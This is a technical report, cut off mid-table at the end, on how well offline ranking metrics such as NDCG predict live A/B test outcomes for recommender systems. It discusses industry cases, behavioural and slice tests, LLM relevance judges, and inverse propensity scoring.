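In 2019 Lucas Bernardi and two colleagues at the travel site Booking.com published an account of about 150 models in use there. One of its charts compares offline gains with business results. According to the passages quoted by Motohashi (2019) in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, each point compares a new model with one whose value a randomised trial had already shown. The axes give the relative change in an offline metric (AUC for classifiers, mean reciprocal rank for rankers) and in a business metric such as conversion.

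Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between offline and live performance. The chart covers 46 models in 23 pairs, so a 90% interval would run from about −0.44 to 0.26. That rules out a strong positive correlation among these models, but not a modest one.

A blog summary of the paper, *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), gives the explanations that the Booking.com team offered:

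- A product may already deliver nearly all the value that a model can add.
- The old and new models may agree for most users, which leaves few people whose experience changes.
- A model can improve a stand-in for the business metric, such as clicks, without improving the metric itself.
- Very accurate predictions can unsettle people.

In Motohashi's example, the old model is right 80% of the time. The new model corrects half of the old one's errors but adds new errors in 5% of cases, so the two differ in only 15% of cases. If affected and unaffected users otherwise convert at the same rate, a 2% gain in conversion among affected users would be a gain of about 0.3% over all users, which a test on all traffic could easily miss.

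Data Science Central quotes an example from the paper of the gap between clicks and conversion. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on screen. People clicked to compare them, had too many near-identical options, and booked less. This model would have scored well on a held-out test that used clicks as labels.

Slower responses may also have hidden some of the gains. When the team deliberately increased the site's delay by about 30%, conversions fell by about 0.5%. A larger model that ranks better can lose a live test just because it runs more slowly.

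The correlation is a limited guide to ranking because it pools classifiers with rankers and covers several business metrics. A 1% gain in AUC for one product may not be comparable to a 1% gain in reciprocal rank for another, so offline scores could predict results fairly well within each product and still show no correlation across all products.

### Adding a second offline metric

If one offline score leaves live behaviour open, a second score may narrow it down. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested this at OTTO, a German online retailer. Their recommender learns from two losses, one for predicting which product a person clicks next and one for predicting whether the person orders it:

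$$L=\pi_{\text{click}}L_{\text{click}}+\pi_{\text{order}}L_{\text{order}},\qquad \pi_{\text{click}}+\pi_{\text{order}}=1$$

This resembles Airbnb's mix of booking and price losses, except that Airbnb fixed the weight before training. OTTO's training procedure repeatedly draws random weights and gives them to the network as an input, with an extra term that keeps the results for different weights distinct. After training, engineers can choose any weights when the model serves a request, so they don't have to train and host a separate model for each configuration.

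Wilm and Normann split the site's users into five equal groups with different weights and ran the test for two weeks in 2024, with about 26.5 million impressions in total. They used two offline metrics. Recall@20 is the share of clicked products that the model had ranked in its top 20. Order density, or OD@20, is the share of those top-20 clicks that ended in an order. These are the results of their four regressions:

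| Offline metric | Live metric | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click-through rate | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| OD@20 | Orders per click | 1.26 | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × OD@20 | Units sold | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.04 |

A 1% rise in recall went with 0.9% more clicks per impression and 0.2% fewer orders per click. The net effect was roughly 0.7% more orders. A team looking only at recall would have expected the extra clicks but not the lower conversion, which order density shows.

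An invented test set of 1,000 clicks makes the use for tied configurations clearer:

| Setting | Clicked products in the top 20 | Of these, ordered | Recall@20 | OD@20 | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 0.40 | 5.0% | 0.020 |
| B | 400 | 24 | 0.40 | 6.0% | 0.024 |
| C | 440 | 21 | 0.44 | 4.8% | 0.021 |

A and B tie on recall, but B's top 20 includes more of the products that people went on to buy. C follows the pattern at OTTO, with higher recall, lower order density and a higher score when the two are multiplied. That score is the share of all test clicks that were both in the top 20 and followed by an order. It ranks models in the same order as recall on ordered products alone, which any shop with order data can compute.

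OTTO's experiment didn't include a pair like A and B. Across its five settings, order density falls as recall rises, so each measure nearly determines the other, and the second and fourth regressions provide largely the same information. To show that order density adds information, the test would need settings with equal recall and different order density.

The small p-values also need caution because they are calculated as if each impression were a separate observation. The offline metrics take only five values, which are few for predicting the result of a sixth setting. All five settings share one trained network, so seed noise didn't affect the comparison, but the test can't show whether the slopes would be the same after retraining.

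For models with a single objective, Wilm and Normann suggest adding an artificial second loss that pushes the predictions towards the same score for every product. Raising the weight of this loss gradually worsens the recommendations, and the team can see how the offline and live metrics fall together. The resulting models differ mainly in quality, so comparing them reveals little about models that are equally good offline but recommend different products.

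### An earlier attempt to predict clicks

Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) had already tried combining offline metrics. Their paper, *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, considered 17 of them. The accuracy metrics all correlated above 0.9 with one another, so computing several of them adds little. Diversity, coverage and serendipity (recommending things that are both unexpected and useful) behaved differently from accuracy.

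They averaged each metric over ten-minute periods and fitted a linear regression to the click-through rate in the same periods. They then used the regression to predict the click-through rate in later periods not used to fit it. The table gives the typical error in units of 0.0001; for Swissinfo, this is the average over three recommenders. The first and last datasets are from live news sites, and the Yahoo clicks came from a simulation based on randomly displayed articles.

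| Inputs to the regression | Swissinfo | Yahoo | Le Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 5.04 | 2.90 | 5.38 |
| Accuracy, diversity, coverage and serendipity | 2.03 | 1.79 | 2.35 |
| None (a constant click-through rate) | 4.58 | 2.45 | 10.01 |

On two of the three datasets, predicting click-through from accuracy alone was worse than assuming that it never changed. The four metrics together did much better. But the regressions predict how one recommender's click-through varies over the day, not which of two recommenders will win. Their coefficients also differed between sites and between algorithms, and Maksai and colleagues found no formula that worked everywhere.

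They did apply a related method to a hyperparameter on a live site. Four blends of two recommenders gave between 20% and 80% of the weight to the most-read articles, and a regression estimated from recent clicks whether each blend should give them more or less. During the day, the estimates favoured less weight for all four blends, and the 20% blend had the highest click-through. In the first two periods, they favoured more weight for the 40% blend, and the 60% blend did get more clicks. This method can steer a live system, but it can't replace a live test because the regression needs fresh clicks.

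### How range changes the success rate

Amazon's 93.9% and Booking.com's correlation of −0.1 look contradictory, but a single relation between offline and live results could produce both. Suppose that, over many pairs of models, the NDCG gap and the live gap are jointly normal with a mean of zero and a correlation $\rho$. The two gaps then have the same sign with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

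Agreement of 93.9% corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.98, an extremely close relation. For a pair whose NDCG gap is $x$ standard deviations, the probability becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\,|x|}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the same $\rho$, this gives:

| NDCG gap, in standard deviations of all gaps | Chance that the offline winner also wins live |
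|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 52% |

A metric that ranks 94% of all pairs correctly can do barely better than chance on the closest ones. The correlation also falls when the gaps are smaller. If a team compared only models whose NDCG gaps were a tenth as spread out, it would find a correlation of about 0.46, or 0.10 if they were a fiftieth as spread out. Booking.com's new models competed with models that had already won a trial, so their NDCG gaps may have covered a narrow range.

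This calculation assumes that the part of the live difference that NDCG doesn't explain stays the same size as the NDCG gap shrinks. Models with nearly equal NDCG sometimes show nearly the same lists, in which case the unexplained part shrinks too, so agreement would fall less steeply and mistakes would do less harm. The assumption is more likely to hold for tied models whose lists overlap little, such as those trained on the Foursquare data.

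Range also can't explain cases where a model with a large offline lead lost live, such as the news site where the setting with 19% higher NDCG got fewer clicks. There, the offline test and the live metric measured different things.

### Labels, domains and stages

Offline scores seem to predict best when the labels count the same thing as the live metric. Amazon's purchase labels matched a live metric of units purchased. At OTTO, recall on clicked products tracked clicks, and the metric that included orders tracked units sold. Shopee, a marketplace in South-East Asia, judges its search engine by orders per user. *Residual Multi-Task Learner for Applied Ranking* (2024) reports that the usual offline metrics did not align well with orders per user. Shopee's engineers adopted a version of recall that weights each product by its orders that day for the query, and kept NDCG as a secondary check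 because it followed the live metric only to some extent.

Shopee's metric gives more credit for bestsellers and the one Kasalický and colleagues recommend gives less, yet both teams report a closer match with live results. They can both be right if the best correction depends on the task. Someone who searches for a phone charger may be happy with the one most people buy, but a bestseller recommended below a product may add as little as a top story recommended below a news article. Shopee also used its metric at an early stage, where a model only has to pass good candidates to a later ranker.

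A metric that measures only the order within a list can be misleading, even when its labels come from real purchases. *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* (2020) describes a re-ranking model that had a poor offline AUC but raised conversion by more than 2%. AUC was still unreliable when the team computed it on the lists that each model had displayed live. If a list has one good product above nine irrelevant ones, and every buyer chooses the top one, its AUC is perfect. A list of ten good products might sell more and still get a lower score. NDCG has the same weakness because it divides each list's score by the best score possible for that list.

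The team also has to decide what the label means. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) describes a Booking.com model of how flexible travellers are about dates. The model could predict either how many dates a person will look at or whether the person will book different dates from the ones on screen. It can learn the second definition only from people who book, which biases the data towards them. When several definitions looked reasonable, the company tested all of them live.

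How well offline metrics predict live results also depends on where the model sits in the system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compared offline metrics, including NDCG, with live advertising revenue at two stages. The metrics generally tracked revenue more closely at the pre-ranking stage than at the earlier matching stage, where several retrieval methods run in parallel. Changing one of those methods affects only part of what reaches the next stage, and the paper recommends giving the main method a dominant weight to keep the offline metric informative.

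*Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) reports that at a delivery service, offline gains in mean reciprocal rank had consistently led to live wins with earlier rankers. The first version of the service's new ranker raised conversion by 0.16% and the rate at which people tried a new merchant by 5.5%. But advertising revenue fell significantly in two of the three tests, by 0.43% in the last, a loss that an offline metric built from orders would not have revealed. The paper attributes the loss to an advertising system that still ran on a variant of the old ranker.

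Changing the offline method won't remove these differences between domains. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* compared model rankings from ordinary sparse logs with rankings from datasets with dense user feedback. How well the rankings matched depended on the dataset and the target, and no design was best in every case.

### When the live result is wrong

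All of these success rates treat the live winner as the better model, but a live test can pick the wrong one by chance. For two models with estimated results $\hat a$ and $\hat b$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a-\hat b)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a,\hat b)$$

In an A/B test, the two groups contain different people, so the covariance between the two models' estimated scores is about zero. An offline evaluation uses the same data for both models, so a hard set of users lowers both scores together. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1% and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.45%, compared with 1.41% for independent groups. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi (2026) argues on these grounds that an A/B test can choose the worse model more often than an offline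 evaluation does. Konishi's method introduces the same kind of correlation into A/B tests, and on real data it reached the usual error rate with half as many observations.

Noise in the live test could account for some of the failures in the Recombee study. On the fashion shop, each configuration made about 19,100 recommendations to 6,300 users. If 5% of these were clicked, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of about 4.5% of the click-through rate, even if every recommendation is independent. If one configuration's true click-through rate is 3% higher than the other's in relative terms, the live test ranks the two correctly only 75% of the time, so a perfect offline metric would appear to be wrong in a quarter of such comparisons.

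Reducing noise does not reduce bias, however, so a larger offline test on the three news sites would only have made the wrong setting look more certain.

### Keeping a record of past tests

Success rates vary so much between sites that a team's own history is a better guide than Amazon's 93.9%. For each past live test, the team can record the NDCG gap, the live difference and its standard error, then count how often the offline winner also won live, separately for small and large gaps. Twenty close pairs may be too few to show that offline scores predict the winner. If the offline winner won live in 14 of them, the 95% interval for its success rate is 48% to 85%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. With 35 wins in 50 pairs, the interval is 56% to 81%.

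Few teams have that many tests of close pairs. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with live results for 20 candidates that went through full A/B tests. The model writes code rather than ranking items, but the statistical problem is the same. GitHub's team corrected its p-values for the number of metric pairs it had tried, and concluded that the data suggest hypotheses about particular outcomes but don't validate an offline ranking of candidates. The team had not checked the fitted relations on candidates left out of the fit, and the Recombee result lacks the same check.

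Until a team has such a record, it is safer to follow the usual practice of filtering models by NDCG and choosing among the rest with a live test. The retailer in *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) does this. It uses NDCG@8 during development and draws conclusions about production only from a two-week A/B test, with 5% of search traffic for each variant. The threshold for discarding models should be loose enough to keep those tied with the best one, because there is so little evidence that NDCG can order them.

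## Behavioural tests before release

Filtering by NDCG can leave more tied configurations than a team can test live. Behavioural tests narrow the choice by comparing what the configurations recommend, without showing anything to users. They can reveal that one configuration favours cheaper products or a different group of suppliers, but most can't show whether users would mind.

### Comparing two models over the full inventory

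The basic test needs only the two models, recent queries and a copy of the catalogue:

1. Draw a random sample of recent queries, with the inventory, prices and availability at the time of each one.
2. Rank everything available with both models, and apply the live site's filters and business rules. Re-ranking only the logged results would repeat the limitation of Airbnb's offline test.
3. Measure the overlap of the two first pages for each query. Do the same for two seeds of the current configuration, to see how much change comes from retraining alone.
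4. List the items that only the new model shows (promoted) and those that only the old model shows (dropped). Compare their price, age, popularity, supplier and topic.
5. Sort the queries by overlap and read the lists that differ most, along with some chosen at random.

If the two lists have $k$ items each and share $s$ of them, the average price of a page changes by

$$\frac{k-s}{k}\,(\bar p_{\text{promoted}}-\bar p_{\text{dropped}})$$

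Suppose two top-ten lists share seven products, and the three promoted products cost $80 on average while the three they replace cost $110. The average price on the page falls by $9.

The random sample shows how much change to expect across the site. The queries with the least overlap are unrepresentative, but they are the best place to look for faults, such as one supplier filling the page.

Recording where the old model ranked each promoted item also helps. An item that moves from 12th place to 8th may well have a label in the logs, but one that comes from 900th place almost certainly has none, so a tie in NDCG is no evidence that it belongs on the first page. In Airbnb's experiment with the price loss, this check could have shown how many cheap listings came from far down the old ranking.

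Price shifts are easy to catch because a page's average price doesn't depend on how users respond. When Airbnb removed price from its network, average price fell 5.7% in live traffic, confirming what Haldar and colleagues had seen in offline analysis. The sample can be fairly small. If the price change has a standard deviation of 15% across queries, 2,500 queries give a standard error of 0.3%, enough to detect the 3.3% fall in the price-loss experiment. But a price comparison can't show that bookings will fall too.

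Airbnb's TopBot tool uses a single model to rank the listings for each test query, then compares the features of the top listings with those of the bottom ones. Haldar and colleagues found lower prices at the top but a similar distribution of reviews at both ends, which suggested that the model was not using reviews as they had expected. Running the tool on two models with equal NDCG would show whether they favour different kinds of listing. It wouldn't show why, since cheap listings may rank high because they are small or central rather than because they are cheap.

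### Slice tests

A slice test computes NDCG separately for parts of the test set, such as user groups, regions, new items or rare queries. It catches cases where a gain for a large group hides a loss for a small one.

At Airbnb, NDCG was 6% lower for new listings than for established ones. To find out why, Haldar and colleagues removed every feature based on past guest activity, such as the number of bookings. NDCG fell by 4.5%, so the model relied heavily on information that new listings lack. The team then filled in the missing values with averages from nearby listings with the same guest capacity. In an A/B test, bookings of new listings rose by 14% and total bookings by 0.38%.

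Slices based on the held-out item can be misleading. If a slice contains only searches that ended in the booking of a new listing, any model that moves new listings up will score better on it, even if it also moves them up in searches where nobody wants them. The searches it makes worse appear only in the other slices.

With many slices, some will differ by chance. If two models are equally good everywhere and a team tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Three standard corrections tighten the limit that each p-value has to meet. Here they are for five slices with invented p-values:

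| Slice | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare queries | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| New items | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Northern region | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Mobile users | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Southern region | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of slices and flags only the rare-queries slice. Holm starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that misses its limit, which means it also flags the new-items slice. Both keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the last row that meets its limit and flags every slice down to that row, four in this case. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, provided the tests are independent or positively related. It suits a first screening, where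 a flag only prompts a further check on fresh queries. Holm is better if a flag blocks the release.

All three corrections make it easier to miss a real loss in a small slice. With 500 rare queries and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the per-query difference, the standard error is 0.009. Under Bonferroni with 20 slices, a difference would have to reach about 0.027 to be significant, so a true loss of 0.02 would usually be missed. For a group whose results must not get worse, a non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance is safer. The team should also repeat the test over several training seeds, because retrained models differ most on rare items.

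### How the score responds to one feature

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows how one item's score changes with one of its features. Haldar and colleagues took the listings from a single search, varied each listing's price while holding its other features fixed, and plotted a curve of score against price for each one.

They had first tried partial dependence plots, which average such curves over many examples. Those showed gently sloping straight lines, as if price had only a mild effect, which contradicted everything else the team knew. Averaging can hide strong effects that run in opposite directions, as in this invented case:

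| Price | Score of a studio | Score of a villa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $150 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $250 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The ICE plots showed that the original network's scores already fell as price rose, and plots for a random selection of other searches showed the same pattern. After Airbnb moved to the model that compares each listing with an ideal one, some curves peaked at particular prices instead, which raised the question of whether a poor listing could climb just by choosing the right price. The peaks appeared only for high-quality listings that already ranked near the top, while the scores of most average listings still fell as price rose. Haldar and colleagues found this reassuring but say none of their analysis is hard evidence that the model had learned the right price for a trip.

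To compare two tied configurations, a team can draw both sets of curves for the same search. The two models' scores may be on different scales, so plotting the listing's rank at each price is better than plotting its score. The curves show differences in how the models treat price, age or rating, even if the two first pages look alike today. They miss effects that appear only when several features change together.

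ICE plots can also be misleading where they combine feature values that never occur together, such as a large villa for $20 a night. Airbnb had encountered this problem earlier with a test that shuffled one feature's values across listings and measured how much worse the ranking became. The number of rooms came out as one of the most important features, which Haldar and colleagues considered nonsensical. They attributed this to the shuffling, which had created listings that could not exist.

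### Scaling a feature

In a cruder check from the same 2018 paper, Haldar and colleagues took a feature such as price, multiplied all its values in the test set by two, three and four, and recomputed NDCG. NDCG changed very little, although the network had never seen such values. They call this a sanity check and say that the real test is live performance.

One reason for caution is that Airbnb transformed features with long tails before the network received them:

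$$x=\log\frac{1+v}{1+\text{median}}$$

Their 2020 paper expresses price in this form. With a median of $100, prices of $100 and $200 become 0 and 0.688. Doubling both prices gives 0.688 and 1.379. The difference barely changes, from 0.688 to 0.691, so a network that responds roughly linearly to $x$ will keep the two listings in the same order. Stable NDCG then results mostly from the transformation.

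A model that ignores price would also pass, and so could two models with opposite price preferences. Because the test uses NDCG, it can't detect changes among unlabelled items. The test catches a network that fails on unfamiliar values, for example after a currency error, but it is nearly useless for telling two tied models apart.

Comparing the lists before and after the change is more sensitive. Khirbat, Castells and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System*, did this with GPT-3.5, already an old language model at the time. They gave it 20 films with a user's ratings and asked for five recommendations. Then they doubled the ratings and the scale, so that 4 out of 5 became 8 out of 10. Kendall's rank correlation with the original list was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they repeated the original request. The doubled version was not quite equivalent,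 since the prompt still gave 1 as the lowest rating instead of 2. Adding one point to every rating and to both ends of the scale avoided this flaw and gave a correlation of 0.50.

Without the repeated request, a reader couldn't tell how much of the drop came from the new scale and how much from the model's randomness.

### RecList and EvalRS

Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond NDCG*, introduced RecList, an open-source package that runs a set of behavioural tests on any recommender. Besides accuracy, coverage and popularity bias, it tests three kinds of behaviour:

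- **Slices.** How does accuracy vary by brand, item popularity or any other grouping?
- **Being less wrong.** When the model misses the held-out item, how close is its recommendation? For someone who went on to watch *When Harry Met Sally*, *You've Got Mail* is a better miss than *Terminator*.
- **Rules of the task.** A cable is a sensible suggestion for someone buying a television, but a television is a poor suggestion for someone buying a cable.

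They tried it on a sportswear shop, where the task was to recommend products to go with those in the basket. They tested three recommenders. One used prod2vec, which places products close together if people view them in the same sessions, and another was Google's commercial service. The third, also commercial, was clearly less accurate, so it is not in the table.

| | prod2vec | Google |
|---|---|---|
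| Hit rate (held-out item in the top ten) | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| Coverage | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Average distance between categories | 1.13 | 1.59 |

With about 2,500 test cases, each hit rate has a standard error of 0.008, so the two models are tied on hit rate. But Google's service recommended twice as much of the catalogue and drew on more distant categories, which is useful when the aim is to complement a purchase. The prod2vec model was 40% more accurate on rare items, while Google's was 200% more accurate on the most viewed ones. The prod2vec model also did particularly well on Asics products and slightly worse on Nike products.

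Google led by 12% on reciprocal rank, so the two models might not have tied on NDCG. Some slices may also contain very few hits. Chia and colleagues caution that legal and financial limits ruled out a perfect comparison, and they present the results as a demonstration of the method. Their measure of how wrong a miss is also has a weakness, because it uses prod2vec distances and so shares some assumptions with one of the models under test.

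The package became the basis of EvalRS, a public competition that Tagliabue, Attanasio and colleagues (2022), in *EvalRS*, built on listening histories from Last.fm. Entrants recommended 100 songs to each user. The organisers scored accuracy, diversity and the quality of misses, and compared miss rates by gender, country, listening history, artist popularity and song popularity. If $M$ is the overall miss rate and $M_i$ is the rate in group $i$ of $n$ groups, the gap is

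$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|M_i-M|$$

The winning entry came from Park, Kim and Kim (2022), in *Item-based Variational Auto-encoder for Fair Music Recommendation*. Their paper also gives results for the organisers' baseline and for BPR-MF, a matrix-factorisation model:

| | Baseline | BPR-MF | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.0363 | 0.0372 | 0.0161 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.0037 | 0.0025 | 0.0017 |
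| Gap by song popularity | 0.0111 | 0.0230 | 0.0023 |
| Gap by artist popularity | 0.0072 | 0.0102 | 0.0010 |
| Gap by listening history | 0.0224 | 0.0163 | 0.0029 |

The baseline and BPR-MF have almost the same hit rate, but BPR-MF's performance gap between songs of different popularity is twice as large, and its gap between users with different listening histories is smaller. Their reciprocal ranks differ by a third, so they aren't strictly tied, and their scores come from different stages of the competition.

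The winning entry had the smallest gaps and less than half the baseline's hit rate. Low accuracy makes small gaps easier to achieve, and a model that never finds the right song for anyone has no gaps. Park and colleagues point out this problem and propose dividing the spread between groups by the hit rate, because a gap of 0.01 is 5% of a hit rate of 0.2 but 50% of a hit rate of 0.02. By their figures, this puts an earlier and much more accurate version of their model ahead on artist popularity. However, applying their formula to the group miss rates in the same table gives the opposite order, so the example is less convincing than their argument for dividing by the hit rate.

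Such tests can only use the information attached to each item. The next edition, *EvalRS 2023. Well-Rounded Recommender Systems For Real-World Deployments* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2023), added moods, lyrics and topics for 48% of the songs. A shop that doesn't record suppliers or topics can't test for differences in them.

### Measuring disagreement between retrained models

Retraining each configuration several times separates the effect of the hyperparameters from training noise, and recent work on classifiers shows how to summarise the results. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define a conflict ratio for each case. If $n_1$ of the near-best models answer yes and $n_0$ answer no, it is

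$$c=\frac{\min(n_1,n_0)}{n_1+n_0}$$

The conflict ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The δ-ambiguity is the share of cases whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold δ. At δ = 0 it is the ordinary ambiguity, which counts a case even if only one model out of hundreds differs from the rest.

To estimate these measures, they find the most accurate model, train many others with different hyperparameters and seeds, and keep those within a set tolerance of the best. They also train each model on a bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the training data. In an artificial dataset where half the cases had outcomes as random as a coin toss, 10,000 models trained on the same data gave a value for the conflict that was far too low, while 200 trained on bootstrap samples came close to the true value. On a dataset about reoffending, about 500 models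 gave an ambiguity of 48%, against 52% for a complete list of more than two million near-best decision trees.

These results are for decision trees that give yes-or-no answers, with a tolerance of ten percentage points of accuracy, far looser than a tie in this report's sense. The procedure carries over to ranking if the question becomes whether a model puts an item in the top $k$. Suppose a team retrains one configuration 20 times and looks at the top three for one query:

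| Product | Models with it in the top three | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 18 | 0.10 |
| C | 11 | 0.45 |
| D | 9 | 0.45 |
| E | 2 | 0.10 |

Ambiguity over these five products is 80%, but only C and D have a conflict ratio above 0.4. They are about equally likely to take the third slot. If another configuration puts C in the top three in 19 of 20 runs, the hyperparameters probably caused the change. With 20 runs, a share near one half has a standard error of 0.11, so only large differences are clear. Few teams can retrain a large ranker hundreds of times to reduce that error.

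A conflict ratio of zero doesn't prove that all near-best models agree, since models outside the tested set might differ. Models can also agree and all be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) warn in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They use disagreement among equally accurate classifiers to decide which cases to send to a human expert. A search team could likewise send reviewers the queries its models disagree on most, but it would miss queries where every model has learned the same popularity bias.

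### Language models as relevance judges

Reviewers can read only a small share of the changed results. A language model can label far more, including items that no user has seen, which are the main gap in held-out NDCG. The labels are useful only if they agree with people's judgement and behaviour.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, tested this for product advertisements. In *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) group similar products in a user's history and give each group a weight that grows with the number of events and is higher for purchases. The LLM judge compares each candidate product with each group and labels it exact, similar, substitute, complementary or irrelevant. A candidate counts as relevant if the groups it matches have a total weight of at least 7, so it normally has to fit several of the user's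 interests.

The judge reached an F1 score of 0.869 on 10,000 examples with human-audited labels. But two language models proposed those labels and people settled the disagreements, so errors that both models made may remain in the labels. One of those models was also used to train the judge.

Zhang and colleagues then compared six ways of retrieving products over 30 days. The share of relevant products had a correlation of 0.97 with the share that users went on to buy, while NDCG computed from the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.55. With six methods, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.75 to 1.00 and −0.47 to 0.94. The methods ranged from random selection to showing people products they had already looked at, and such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely. Across daily results for two methods, the share of relevant products had a correlation of 0.50 with conversion rate and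 0.35 with the share bought. The team had picked the threshold of 7 using the same daily data, so these figures may also be slightly too high.

There were also four A/B tests, each comparing a new retrieval model with its predecessor:

| New model | Gain in judged relevance | Gain in click-through | Gain in conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based, first | 37% | 0.15% | 1.47% |
| Content-based, second | 50% | 0.21% | 4.98% |
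| Engagement-based, first | 17% | 0.35% | 2.60% |
| Engagement-based, second | 15% | 0.21% | 2.19% |

Relevance and both live metrics rose in every test, but the size of the relevance gain poorly predicted the size of the live gain. No test included a model that the judge rated worse or equal, so the results don't show that the judge would detect a harmful release or choose correctly between tied models.

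A judge like this can catch irrelevant products that a new model moves up from far down the catalogue. It is less suited to detecting differences in price or general appeal. The method that recommended popular products came third of the six on purchases but fifth on judged relevance, so relying on the judge could undervalue bestsellers, whereas logs usually overvalue them.

### Deciding which differences are acceptable

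These tests don't determine how much accuracy to give up for more coverage. EvalRS had to weigh such trade-offs to rank its entries, and the organisers later found that the weights were not what they had intended. They had rescaled each metric by the distance between a baseline and the best early entry, then given fairness and behaviour slightly more weight than accuracy. *E Pluribus Unum* (Chia, Attanasio and colleagues, 2023), a review of the competition, estimates that the gap by listening history in effect counted 14 times as much as hit rate. The organisers set a minimum hit rate to keep out inaccurate models, but many entries settled just above it. A team that pushes a hyperparameter until NDCG starts to drop similarly settles near the lowest accuracy it will accept.

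A team can discard a configuration without weighting the measures if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. To choose among the rest, Chia and colleagues suggest using past models to estimate how much accuracy usually changes when each other metric changes by a given amount. They treat the importance of each metric as an operational decision for people to make.

The people who answer for the consequences should set the limits. Whoever is responsible for pricing can say whether a 3% fall in average price is welcome, and an editor can say how much sport belongs on a news page. A limit on shifts between suppliers may need input from the staff who manage those contracts, and a limit on losses for one region or gender may need legal advice. Engineers can set the limits for training noise. It is best to agree all the limits before anyone sees the results, because afterwards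 it is tempting to accept whatever the favoured model does.

Human judgement matters most for rare but serious errors. At Snap, an automated loop wrote the judge's guidelines and kept a new rule only if it clearly improved accuracy on a set of labelled examples. The loop repeatedly missed products meant for the wrong gender or age group, because the examples contained too few such mismatches to affect the score. Human reviewers added a rule that any such mismatch counts as irrelevant.

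## Estimating live performance from logs

If a system chose some of its recommendations at random, its log can sometimes show which of two tied configurations users would respond to better, without a live test. Such a log contains real responses to items that a new configuration would recommend. Researchers call using the log this way off-policy evaluation because the data comes from a different model, or policy, than the one being evaluated.

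### Replay and inverse propensity scoring

Suppose a site has one slot and two products, X and Y, to put in it. On each of 1,000 visits, the logging system shows X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.2. X appears 800 times and gets 40 clicks, and Y appears 200 times and gets 20.

Replay keeps only the visits where the new model would have shown the same product as the logging system and computes the click rate on those. A model that always shows Y is left with 200 visits and 20 clicks, or 10%, while one that always shows X is left with 800 visits and 40 clicks, or 5%.

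Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) instead gives each click a weight:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of visits and $r_i$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The logging system had probability $\mu(a_i\mid x_i)$ of showing item $a_i$ to visitor $x_i$, and the new model has probability $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)$. For the model that always shows Y, each click on Y has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and clicks on X have a weight of zero. The estimated click rate is 20 × 5 / 1,000, or 10%. For the model that always shows X, each click on X has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the estimate is 40 × 1.25 / 1,000, or 5%.

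The two methods give the same estimate here because the probabilities were the same on every visit, but most systems show a product more often to people who are likely to click on it. Suppose half of the 1,000 visitors are sports fans, and 15% of fans and 5% of the others would click on Y. The logging system shows Y to fans with probability 0.4 and to the others with probability 0.04. The log has about 200 fans who saw Y, with 30 clicks, and 20 others, with one click. Replay gives 31/220, or 14.1%. IPS weights the fans' clicks by 2.5 and the other click by 25, which gives the correct 10%.

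If the logging system had never shown Y, neither method could evaluate it. Replay would divide zero by zero, and IPS would return 0%, which looks like an estimate but only means that the log has no records of Y. Held-out NDCG has the same missing-label problem, which no reweighting can solve.

### Rare choices and large weights

IPS gets noisier as the logging system shows an item less often. In the first example, with a true click rate of 10% for Y and 1,000 visits:

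| Probability of showing Y | Expected displays of Y | Weight of each click | Standard error of the 10% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
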